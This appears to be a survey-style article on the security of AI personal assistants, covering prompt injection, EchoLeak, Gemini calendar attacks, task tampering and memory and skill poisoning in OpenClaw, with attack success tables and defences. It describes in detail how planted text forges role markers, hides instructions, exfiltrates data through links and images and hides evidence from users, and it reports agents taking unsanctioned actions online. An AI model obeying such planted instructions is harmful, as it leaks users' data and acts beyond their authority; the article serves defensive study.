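# Security of AI Personal Assistants: Attacks, Hardening and Verification

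## What an AI personal assistant is and how it can be attacked

An AI personal assistant is a computer program that reads a person's mail, calendar, files and web pages and acts for that person through their accounts. It is built around a large language model, a machine-learning system that takes in text (often images and sound too) and produces text piece by piece. Researchers usually call these programs "AI agents". *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, keeps state from one turn to the next, plans and carries out sequences of actions, and changes its environment through tools. This work creates a security problem because much of what an assistant reads comes from other people, some of whom want to control what it does.

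Personal assistants reached a mass market before language models did. Apple launched Siri in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014. Both matched spoken requests to a limited set of commands, such as setting a timer or playing a song. Anyone within earshot of a device could give it a command, and doing this to other people's devices became a common prank. Hackaday's *Prompt Injection* describes the prank as fairly harmless unless the owner had set up the assistant to place Amazon orders.

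Language models freed assistants from a fixed menu of commands. By April 2023 the developer Justin Alvey had a prototype on his phone that transcribed his speech with Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and then used ChatGPT to search his mail and send the replies he dictated. In *Prompt injection*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) pointed out that, by default, nothing would stop this assistant from obeying an incoming email that told it to forward the owner's most interesting messages to a stranger and then delete the evidence.

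### One request through the loop

The model in an AI personal assistant turns a block of input, called the context, into more text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else, such as opening a mailbox. The harness builds the context, and the model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as fetching unread mail. The harness runs the call with the user's own credentials, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message instead of another call.

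Suppose the user asks the assistant to "summarize my inbox". On the first pass, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any notes from earlier sessions, and the request. Outsiders may already have written some of this text. Third parties supply many tools, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists instructions planted in a tool's name or description as a separate attack route. A saved note may repeat a sentence from a web page that the assistant read last month. If the user spoke the request, the transcript may include someone else's words.

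The model now generates a call for the harness to run. In Alvey's prototype, this was a single line of text, a command to get emails with settings for recency, read status and importance. The harness runs the call and pastes the senders, subject lines and message bodies into the context. This step can add a lot of text from strangers, since anyone who has the email address can write to it.

On the second pass, the model may write the summary immediately, or it may request an attachment or a linked page, which adds text by that item's author to the context. The user would never see some of this text. For example, a browser does not display the comments in a page's source code, but the harness may well pass them to the model. Finally, the assistant may save a note about what it read, so a stranger's sentence can appear in the context of an unrelated request weeks later.

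Summarizing requires only tools that read. A general-purpose assistant will often also have tools that send and delete, because the next request may need them. Kim and colleagues note that in traditional software, programmers largely fix the order of operations in advance, whereas an agent can choose its next operation based on whatever its context contains. Anyone who can add to the context therefore has some chance of choosing that operation.

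### Instructions and data in one stream

Developers use special markers to tell the model which parts of the context are orders. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how this works. A chat window shows separate turns, but the model receives one continuous string containing the developer's rules, the user's words, fetched web pages and the model's own earlier output. The markers divide this string into roles, and the marker for tool results is supposed to mean that the text after it is information, not orders.

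These markers began as a formatting trick. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, continued whatever text it was given, so it might follow a question with another question instead of an answer. People learned to lay out their prompts like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. ChatGPT turned this layout into markers in 2022, and software now inserts them in places where users cannot. A marker for tool results came later, first for the output of simple functions and then for everything an agent fetches from outside.

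Ye and colleagues tested how strongly the markers influence a model. They wrapped identical snippets of neutral text in the markers of each role and trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity, to identify which role's markers surrounded a piece of text. Then they applied it to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The probe classified the model's private reasoning as reasoning. Its scores hardly changed when they deleted every marker or when they marked the entire conversation as user text, which showed that writing style affected theスcores more than the markers did.

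The same effect showed up in attacks. The team gave a coding agent a file of secrets and asked it to summarize a web page that contained an order to upload the file. They tried 212 versions of a short phrase saying where the order came from. The more strongly the probe scored the order as user text, the more likely the agent was to carry it out. So an attacker has little need to forge a real marker, which providers' software prevents anyway, because sounding like the user makes the agent more likely to obey. These probes need access to a model's internals, so outsiders cannot run them on the closed models behind most commercial assistants. How much the newest of those models depend on style is therefore an open question.

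### How the attack got its name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, asked to translate a text, instead followed an instruction in the text. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had already used the phrase that May, and in the same month Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. It works when a carelessly written program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so that a visitor can type a fragment of command language and the database will run it.

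Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for a model interface with the same separation. Within days, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), he admitted that he had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably, and by April 2023 he considered such a separation extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the models of the time.

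David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and data differently by design, so a fix can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text, from all the text so far. Training and markers add a distinction that the underlying mechanism lacks, so on this view it may never be possible to eliminate the attack. Attacks can still become less likely to succeed. In June 2026 Willison, a long-standing sceptic of the defences, wrote that the laboratories' training did appear to make injections much harder to pull off, but he still advised against any deployment in which one success could do irreversible damage.

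In the 2022 examples, the attacker typed straight into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can instead plant instructions in material the assistant is likely to retrieve, and named this indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues tested it by feeding prepared content to a mock assistant they built on GPT-4, which could search, open web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. One planted email got the assistant to send the same instructions to the user's contacts, where other assistants might read them, so the text could spread like a computer worm. Another injection saved part of itself in the notes and took effect again in a new session when the user asked about the previous conversation.

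Greshake and colleagues also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, a real product, by hiding text in the source of pages open in the browser. When instructed to learn the user's name without raising suspicion, the chatbot came up with its own small talk to do so. They reported demonstrations but no success rates, and some attacks were fragile. Injections against a code-completion tool, for example, worked far less well inside larger programs. The paper showed that an assistant can be attacked through the text it reads, and that the attacker may only have to state a goal.

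### Jailbreaks, software bugs and accidents

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking (Willison, 2024), in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. A jailbreak usually just embarrasses the developer, whereas an indirect injection harms the user. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as somebody else's problem. The confusion also suggests the wrong defence, because a model that refuses to explain how to make napalm has no comparable reason to refuse to forward an email, since forwarding email is fine when the owner asks for it.

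Whether a request is an attack therefore depends on what the user asked for and who sent the request, as well as on its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to do what the document says, but only content to report if the user asked for a summary. Similarly, an email asking for details of a share offering may be routine if it comes from a colleague and an attack if it comes from anyone else.

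Assistants also have ordinary software flaws, which differ from prompt injection. If a bug in the harness lets an outsider run code, a programmer can correct the faulty lines. A prompt injection can succeed even when the harness works as its author intended. The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. In August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger got a coding agent to unpack an archive and run code that loaded a planted file. Willison first discussed this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it was not, because the model had never followed an instruction from the attacker.

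Assistants also do harm without an attacker, for example by deleting the wrong files. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests with live internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances in which agents took unsanctioned action on the internet, some of it against real people and organisations, even though nobody had planted an instruction. Tight limits on what an assistant may do reduce the damage from both accidents and attacks, whereas a filter for planted instructions can't catch accidents.

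### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users there could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operating system also let the compiler write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the compiler to write there, and the output overwrote the billing information.

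Hardy traced the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user hands over a capability for the output file, and the trick fails because the user has none for the billing records. Hardy also observed that the output code was correct when first written and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. An assistant that only reads mail changes in the same way when it gains a tool for sending it.

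The assistant is a deputy of this kind because it holds the user's authority over the mailbox, and the request comes from a stranger's email. The compiler received the file name separately, but the model receives everything in one string. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" for this reason and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be able to do only what that stranger could do.

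### Who attacks, and for what

Kim and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the agent. External attackers can only alter content the agent may retrieve, user-level attackers can write directly into its input, and internal attackers can tamper with the model or its memory. External attackers have the least access and are the most realistic threat to a personal assistant, though they vary considerably in what they can control and see.

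| Attacker | Controls | Can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger sending mail | Subject, body and attachments of their own messages | Any reply or forwarded mail |
| Website owner | The whole page, including parts a browser hides | Each visit, the exact address requested, often which assistant is visiting |
| Publisher of an add-on | Its name, description, instructions and code | Whatever the assistant passes to it |
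| Someone within earshot | Sound reaching the microphone | Spoken replies |

A website owner can use that view to show people one page and assistants another. In July 2026 Ayush Paul demonstrated an attack on Anthropic's Claude that appeared only to visitors whose software identified itself as Claude's, as Willison reported. A co-worker in the user's organisation can be harder to defend against. If a system's policy treats internal mail as trusted, as in an example from Chang and colleagues, the co-worker's message may escape restrictions that apply only to untrusted content. None of these people normally sees the rest of the assistant's context, but they can often get the same assistant for themselves and test attacks until one works.

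Attackers' aims range from petty to serious. Dane Stuckey, then OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave the examples of biasing an assistant's opinion while it shops and, at the other extreme, stealing private data or credentials from email (quoted in Willison, 2025, in the weblog series *Prompt injection*). Attackers can make money from either, or from fraud. For example, Greshake and colleagues had Bing Chat tell a user about a free gift card and ask them to verify their account. They also describe sabotage, such as corrupting an assistant's search queries so that it quietly stops being useful, and influence, such as making a chatbot hide certain sources or slant its summaries to suit a government.

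### The lethal trifecta

Willison attributes the risk of data theft to a combination of three properties, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the assistant follows them by reading the private data and sending it out through the external channel.

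A mail tool alone can give an assistant access to private messages, expose it to text from strangers and let it send data out. Removing the send function may not be enough to prevent leaks. If the assistant can request a web address, it can put a stolen password in the address, and the site's owner can read it in the server's log. The assistant can also put the password in the address of an image or link in its summary, which sends the password out when the image loads or the user clicks the link. Willison notes that vendors have mostly responded to reports of such leaks by closing the particular channel. They cannot do this for a user who combines tools from different makers.

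The trifecta covers only data theft, but an assistant with no channel to the outside can still delete a calendar on a stranger's orders. In October 2025 Meta published a broader "Rule of Two", under which an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, can reach sensitive systems or private data, and can change things or communicate externally. Willison welcomed the addition of changing things but objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe". He argued that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even if it can't reach private data. Meta's Mick Ayzenberg replied that any system that matters to the user counts as sensitive, and the company changed the label to "lower risk". An assistant that answers its owner's mail has all three properties, so under Meta's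 rule it should not work unsupervised.

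## How instructions hidden in content take over an assistant

An indirect prompt injection succeeds when the attacker's text enters the model's context, the model acts on it, the action benefits the attacker, and the user does not notice in time to stop it. Two attacks on widely used products show how each step works.

The first is EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant Microsoft builds into Outlook, Teams and its Office programs. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how one email from a stranger could get Copilot to leak private data from the recipient's messages and files. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

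The second attack, described in *Weaponizing Calendar Invites* by the security company Miggo, affected Google's Gemini assistant. Miggo disclosed in January 2026 that a calendar invitation could get Gemini to copy a user's private meetings into a new event, where the attacker could read them.

### Delivery

Email and calendars are the easiest routes in, because both are designed to accept messages from other people. The EchoLeak email could come from any address. Google Calendar users can choose whether invitations appear on their calendar from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond. With the first setting, a stranger's text appears on the calendar without any action by the user. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, think most people never change the default. They add that a rule against unknown senders does not block invitations from a colleague,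 boss or spouse.

An attacker can also share a document whose file name alone can carry the instructions. The assistant reads a web page whenever the user's request leads there, and an attacker can spread instructions over several pages. Chang and colleagues describe a two-page attack on Devin, a coding agent. The first page got Devin to start a web server for its own files and visit the second page, which got it to open that server to the internet and pass on the address. A filter that checks each page separately checks only half of the attack at a time.

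Some assistants accept a prompt inside a web address, so an attacker can send a link that opens the assistant with a request already filled in. When the victim clicks the link, the assistant receives the attacker's text as the user's own message, which it is supposed to obey. In January 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed Reprompt, a one-click attack that could take data from chatbots such as Microsoft Copilot, as The Hacker News reported.

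Attackers who expect a person to look at the content can hide their instructions. Chang and colleagues distinguish two methods. The first is to put the text where a person won't normally see it, such as in a comment in a web page's source code. Unicode, the standard set of computer characters, also includes characters that most programs don't display, and one demonstration used them to add invisible instructions to a legitimate skill for Claude. The second method is to encode the text so that a person can see it but not read it, for example in Base64, which turns data into a string of letters and digits. A model can often read encoded text even when the filter that checks its input cannot.

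Neither EchoLeak nor the Gemini attack needed hidden text. People ask an assistant about their mail or calendar so that they don't have to read all of it, and they can easily miss an instruction written in plain English.

An email in the mailbox enters the context only when Copilot retrieves it. Copilot answers a question by searching the user's mail, files and chats and adding relevant items to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Systems of this kind commonly turn each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and retrieve the passages nearest to the question. A short email has only one embedding, so it matches few questions.

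Microsoft does not publish how Copilot's search works, so Aim's researchers planned for a typical system. They sent a long email divided into sections, each written to look like a guide to a common office topic such as staff onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions in every section. A search system would split the email into pieces, and each piece could match a different question. Copilot retrieved the email when the researchers asked about various topics, though Ravia gives no retrieval rate.

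Miggo's researchers put their instructions in the description of a calendar event and invited the target. When the target asked about their schedule, Gemini loaded the event along with the rest of the calendar.

### Obedience

Once the text is in the context, the attacker needs the model to act on it, and one way is to fake a change of speaker. Nassi and colleagues wrote invitation titles for Gemini that began with invented markers indicating that the list of events was over and that instructions followed. The titles ended with a marker suggesting that the user's turn came next. Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on style than on real markers, which may explain why such a crude forgery can work.

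Attackers can also present the harmful step as something the user's task requires. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which the user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF. Claude rejected a destructive command in plain text but decoded and ran an encoded version that the attacker presented as part of the setup. In another case, the attacker posted what looked like an ordinary bug report in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When the user asked an agent to deal with the report, the agent also retrieved information from the user's private repositories.

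Aim's researchers worded the EchoLeak email as a request to the employee who received it, without mentioning AI, and that was enough to get it past the classifier Microsoft used to catch injections. In the email, they asked for the most sensitive information in the rest of the assistant's context. Ravia considers this request the clearest sign of an attack, because an email from outside a company should not influence what happens to data inside it. He calls the problem an "LLM scope violation", and it closely resembles Hardy's confused deputy.

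Miggo's researchers wrote their invitation in the first person, as though the user were asking for help with a chore they always did by hand. The researchers wrote the instructions to take effect only when the user asked about an event. Google already had a separate model checking for malicious prompts, but everything in the text was something a user might really have asked for.

### Changing the details of a task

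In all these attacks, the assistant does something extra for the attacker. An attacker can also leave the task in place and change one of its details. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) calls this task tampering. In its main example, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The refund in the record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts it at $1,074.99. An agent that pays the higher amount uses the right tool for the right task but costs the user an extra $175.

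The buyer can do this without writing any instructions, so Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection by authority instead of wording. They count planted content as an attack if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. If the user had only asked what reason the buyer gave for wanting a refund, a false reason would be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer.

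The Amazon team built 90 test cases in three simulated settings: a company's internal assistant, a maintenance bot for open-source software, and a marketplace. The attacks in each case all aimed at the same harmful outcome but misled the agent about different parts of its decision. The team ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models without a defence, then repeated them with several defences, including a filter that detects and removes suspicious text. The table shows the average share of attacks that produced the harmful outcome.

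| What the planted text targets | Example from the refund case | No defence | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Issue the higher refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Policy adds the repair cost to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A lower refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available actions | The system cannot process a lower amount | 19.0% | 3.9% |
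| The meaning of a figure | The amount shown leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current state | The authorized refund is the higher amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter worked well against text that gave the agent a new goal, which is what most earlier tests used. It did much worse against false statements about the current state or the meaning of a figure. In runs with two of the models, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the goal but only 26% to 34% of these false statements. The models were also most likely to point out manipulation when the text tried to change their goal, and least likely when it misstated a fact.

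Restricting an agent's tool calls hardly helped, because the attacks used calls that the task needed anyway. With Progent, which restricts them, 15.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.0% without a defence. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of their tasks even when not under attack.

Every task in the tests led the agent to the decision the attacker wanted to influence, which inflates these figures because a real attacker cannot arrange this. Every request also specified how to settle that decision, which real users seldom do, and this lowers the figures. Without a defence, attack success ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. None of the five models tested is among today's strongest.

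### Fitting the attack to the user

An attacker who knows what the user has been doing can give a planted instruction a more convincing pretext. *ContextLure* (Han, Sun et al., 2026) studies an attacker who can read but not change an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the assistant, for example through a malicious plugin. The attacker later plants one message in something the assistant will read. If the conversation mentioned a failed transfer, the message can present a payment to the attacker as the way to complete it.

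The team used a language model to write short conversations based on customer-service and similar dialogues. Their system picked a detail from each conversation and wrote an attack around it, making the request sound important, urgent, or necessary to fix a problem. They tried the attacks in AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two widely used sets of simulated tasks for testing agents. In AgentDojo, with Qwen3.5-27B, the success rate rose from 20.3% for the standard attack to 33.8%. In InjecAgent, it rose from 40.8% to 87.3%. The abstract gives 67.4% for AgentDojo, but in the results table that number is the share of users' tasks the agent completed under attack.

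Most of the improvement seems to come from persuasive writing rather than details from the conversation. In a separate comparison on AgentDojo, the standard attack succeeded 24.6% of the time. Rewriting it without details from the conversation raised this to 38.0%, and adding a detail raised it to 44.6%. ChatInject, an older attack that imitates the markers of a chat, came within two percentage points of ContextLure on both sets of tasks. However, the conversations were synthetic and only five messages long, and a real history full of names and plans might give an attacker more details to use.

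Fitting an attack to the user's current task can also make it more likely to succeed, and the attacker does not need access to the conversation to do this. Chang and colleagues ran 40 office tasks from AgentDojo on GPT-5.6-Luna, each with one of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The model resisted all 40 attacks without any added defence. They then had another model rewrite each case so that the attack concerned the same subject as the user's request, depended on a condition, and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded.

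The rewriting made all three changes at once and could alter the user's request as well as the attack, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Still, the same model went from 0% to 17.5% even though nobody searched for weaknesses specific to it. A developer who tests only with standard attacks could easily conclude that a vulnerable assistant is safe.

### How the data gets out

To steal data, an attacker also needs the assistant to send it somewhere the attacker can read it. Aim's researchers had Copilot put the data in the address of a link, a trick that Willison (2025) had already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft had tried to prevent this by having Copilot's software remove links to outside sites from answers. But the software recognized only the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. It missed a variant that puts the address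 on a separate line, so the researchers could still get a link into an answer that would leak data if the user clicked it.

The researchers replaced the link with an image, which a browser loads without a click. But the Copilot page could load images only from a list of approved sites, so the researchers searched those sites for a service that would fetch any address they gave it. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared sites, worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but another in Teams worked without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, Teams fetched the attacker's address, and the stolen data appeared in the attacker's server log.

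An assistant with an email tool can simply write to the attacker. Copilot could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*), so the researchers had to find another way.

In Miggo's attack, Gemini summarized all the user's meetings on a chosen day, including private ones, and wrote the summary into the description of a new calendar event. Miggo found that in many companies' calendar setups the attacker could open this event. The attack would not work if the attacker could not view the user's calendar. In the GitHub case, the agent published the private information in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in the public repository. The security company Praetorian, quoted by The Hacker News, warns that data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to.

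Data can also escape through text on a screen. In another case from Chang and colleagues, an attacker planted instructions in a spreadsheet that the user examined with an assistant in the Mac's Terminal program. The assistant's answer contained data from other rows inside a control sequence, a string of characters that Terminal treats as a command. Terminal then looked up an internet name that included the data, and the lookup sent the data off the computer. The model had only written text, so checking which tools it chose would not have revealed the leak.

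### Keeping the user from noticing

Copilot normally refers to the messages it used for an answer, which could have led the user to the EchoLeak email. The researchers prevented this by asking the "recipient" never to refer to the email, citing compliance reasons. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image. In the Gemini attack, the new event had a harmless title, and Gemini told the user that the time slot was free, a natural reply to a question about their schedule.

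Ravia calls EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim never has to open the email or click on anything. The victim does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email, just as Gemini's user has to ask about the calendar. Nassi and colleagues call their calendar attacks "1/2-click" because the user has to ask. This requirement hardly protects anyone who uses an assistant every day.

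Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and the details became public on 11 June. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. Stripping links blocks the route the researchers found, but it does not stop Copilot from following a request worded for a human reader.

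SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that Google confirmed and fixed the calendar flaw. Miggo's account does not explain what Google changed.

### Fourteen attacks on Gemini

Nassi and colleagues attacked Gemini through a calendar before Miggo did. In February 2025 they reported 14 attack scenarios to Google, covering Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. The attacker needed to know only the victim's email address. In the demonstrations, the instructions were in the title of an invitation or the subject line of an email, and the attack began when the user asked about their events or mail.

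The researchers sorted the scenarios into five classes and rated each scenario's risk twice, first as they found it and then assuming Google had adopted a set of defences they proposed.

| Class | What the attacker controls | Scenarios and risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Answers in the current conversation | Phishing: very high → medium. Abusive messages: high → low. Spam: medium → very low |
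| Long-term memory poisoning | Answers in later conversations | Disinformation: low → very low |
| Tool misuse | Other tools of the agent that read the text | Deleting or adding events: medium → very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Tools of a different agent | Opening windows: critical → medium. Turning on the boiler or lights: high → low |
| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on an Android phone | Streaming video of the user, stealing email, spreading a worm: critical → medium. Stealing meeting details: very high → medium. Locating the user: high → low. Downloading a file: medium → very low |

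To open a window, the researchers had to reach the user's home devices from the calendar. Gemini divides its work among agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices, under a coordinating model. Google allowed only the coordinator to launch an agent and kept each agent's context private. But the coordinator still received the calendar agent's output, which could include the planted instructions. The researchers wrote them to take effect only after the user said something like "thanks". The coordinator then launched the home agent, which opened the window. The delay also made it harder for the user to connect the window with the invitation.

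The attacker used two invitations to steal meeting details. The first got Gemini to add a link to its answer and put the names of the user's events in the link's address. The second got Gemini to open that link when the user said thanks. The attacker's server received the titles of six meetings.

The researchers ran these tests on their own accounts and newly demonstrated 11 of the 14 scenarios. They argued that the same techniques could be used for phishing and to spread a worm. For disinformation, they relied on Rehberger's earlier attack on Gemini's memory.

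Their risk ratings adapt a standard for car security. Each rating combines the worst effect of an attack with a likelihood score, the average of six factors such as the equipment and expertise the attacker needs. They report that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although their own list puts 10 of the 14 (71%) in that range. The likelihood scores are the researchers' judgements, because the study did not measure how often the attacks succeeded.

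For the lower ratings in the table, the researchers also assumed that an attacker would need an AI expert, a cluster of specialized processors, detailed knowledge of the defences, and months of preparation to get past them. This gives a likelihood score of about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack counts as "moderately likely". One of the six factors, how often the attack can be tried, already has the top score. One more point on any of the other five would raise the likelihood above 1.2 and the risk from email theft and opened windows from medium to high.

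Google asked the researchers for 90 days to prepare its own defences, which overlapped only partly with the researchers'. It added user confirmations for sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links, and deployed a classifier to filter out planted instructions. It also reran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held. All users had these protections before the study came out. Google's statement called the attacks "theoretical", though the researchers had sent the company videos of them.

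A Miggo researcher said the later calendar attack worked despite these changes, according to Android Authority. That attack needed only a short paragraph of ordinary English in an event's description, not a cluster of processors. Miggo reports no request for confirmation before Gemini created the new event, so Google's system apparently did not treat adding an event to the user's own calendar as a sensitive action.

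## Poisoned memories, skills and tools

A prompt injection normally stops working when the conversation ends, because the next conversation starts with a fresh context. It lasts longer if the assistant saves the attacker's text to a store that the harness loads, in whole or in part, into later sessions. Most personal assistants now have such a store, which may hold notes about the user, standing rules and installed skills. In a later session, the attacker's text can look like the user's own preference. If the text came from an email, deleting the email doesn't remove the saved copy.

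*Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this with two attacks on websites. In reflected cross-site scripting, the attacker's code runs only when a victim's request carries it to the site. In stored cross-site scripting, the attacker leaves the code on the site, for example in a comment, and it runs for every later visitor. A poisoned memory is like the stored attack, except that the later visitor is always the same user.

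### OpenClaw

Much of the research on stored state uses OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It spread in early 2026 under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot, and was renamed OpenClaw at the end of January. More than 330,000 GitHub users have starred it, according to Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*.

OpenClaw usually runs on the owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. The owner chooses which company's model to use. The assistant can read and change files, run commands, control a browser and use connected accounts such as Gmail.

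An OpenClaw assistant keeps what it knows in ordinary text files. MEMORY.md holds facts and habits it has learned, USER.md describes the owner, SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md set its character and values, and AGENTS.md contains its working rules. The harness loads these files at the start of a session, and the assistant can edit them. The assistant also runs on a schedule, which OpenClaw calls a "heartbeat", to do chores such as checking the inbox. An email can therefore lead the assistant to change its memory while the owner is asleep.

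Owners add abilities to an assistant by installing skills, many from a public registry called ClawHub. A skill contains a description of when to use it, instructions in plain language, and often scripts for the assistant to run.

### Poisoning one kind of state at a time

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, April 2026) divides OpenClaw's stored state into three kinds and tests what happens when an attacker poisons each one. Capability covers the installed skills, identity covers the files about the owner and the assistant's character and rules, and knowledge covers what the assistant has learned.

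The researchers ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to Gmail, the computer's files, and a Stripe payment account in test mode. They chose 12 harmful outcomes, such as emailing the owner's passport scan to a stranger, refunding all recent payments, or deleting the assistant's own files. They tested each model on 12 cases without poisoning and 76 with it, and repeated every case five times.

The researchers first planted the false information or the malicious skill, then sent a request that would trigger it, usually in a new session. In one case, they had the assistant record that the owner regularly refunded a batch of payments. When they later asked for "the usual refund pass", it issued the refunds without asking for confirmation. It had asked for confirmation when the false record was absent. The table shows how often the assistant took the harmful action without checking first.

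| State poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The researchers gave the assistant the false information in direct messages, as its owner would, and installed the malicious skills themselves. The results therefore show how much damage an attacker can do after getting that far, not how likely a stranger's email is to succeed. The knowledge row also mixes two methods, because in half of those cases the researchers planted the false fact earlier in the same conversation instead of in MEMORY.md. When they put it in MEMORY.md before the session began, the later request succeeded 80% to 100% of the time, depending on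 the model.

Malicious skills can carry harmful instructions in their text or harmful code in their scripts. Opus 4.6 followed the instructions only 3.3% of the time but ran the scripts every time. One skill looked up information about an internet address while its script quietly deleted the assistant's files. Opus could run a script without reading it, so its training against suspicious instructions didn't help. GPT-5.4 sometimes read scripts before running them, and script attacks succeeded against it 77.1% of the time.

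The team then tried several defences on Sonnet 4.5. The best was GuardianClaw, a skill that gives the assistant a checklist to go through before any action with real consequences. It cut attack success to 17.5% for poisoned knowledge and 9.2% for poisoned identity, but only to 63.8% for malicious skills. It also had to be in the context from the start of the session; when the researchers installed it but let the assistant decide when to use it, attacks still succeeded 72% to 83% of the time.

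They also tried file protection, an instruction for the assistant to show the owner any lasting change to the knowledge and identity files and wait for approval. Across the four models, the share of malicious changes that went through fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. (That is a 94% reduction, though the abstract reports 97%.) The share of legitimate updates that went through also fell, from 100% to about 6%. Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that an assistant that can learn can also be poisoned, because current models can't reliably tell malicious updates from legitimate ones.

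The test probably overstates how many legitimate updates would be blocked. The researchers checked whether the files had changed, so a legitimate update awaiting the owner's approval apparently counted as blocked. A real owner could approve it, although people who face many such requests may stop reading them. The assistant also couldn't use the sender to tell malicious updates from legitimate ones, because both arrived through the same channel in similar wording. Knowing that an update came from a stranger's email would have given it more evidence.

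### OpenClaw's variants and PASB

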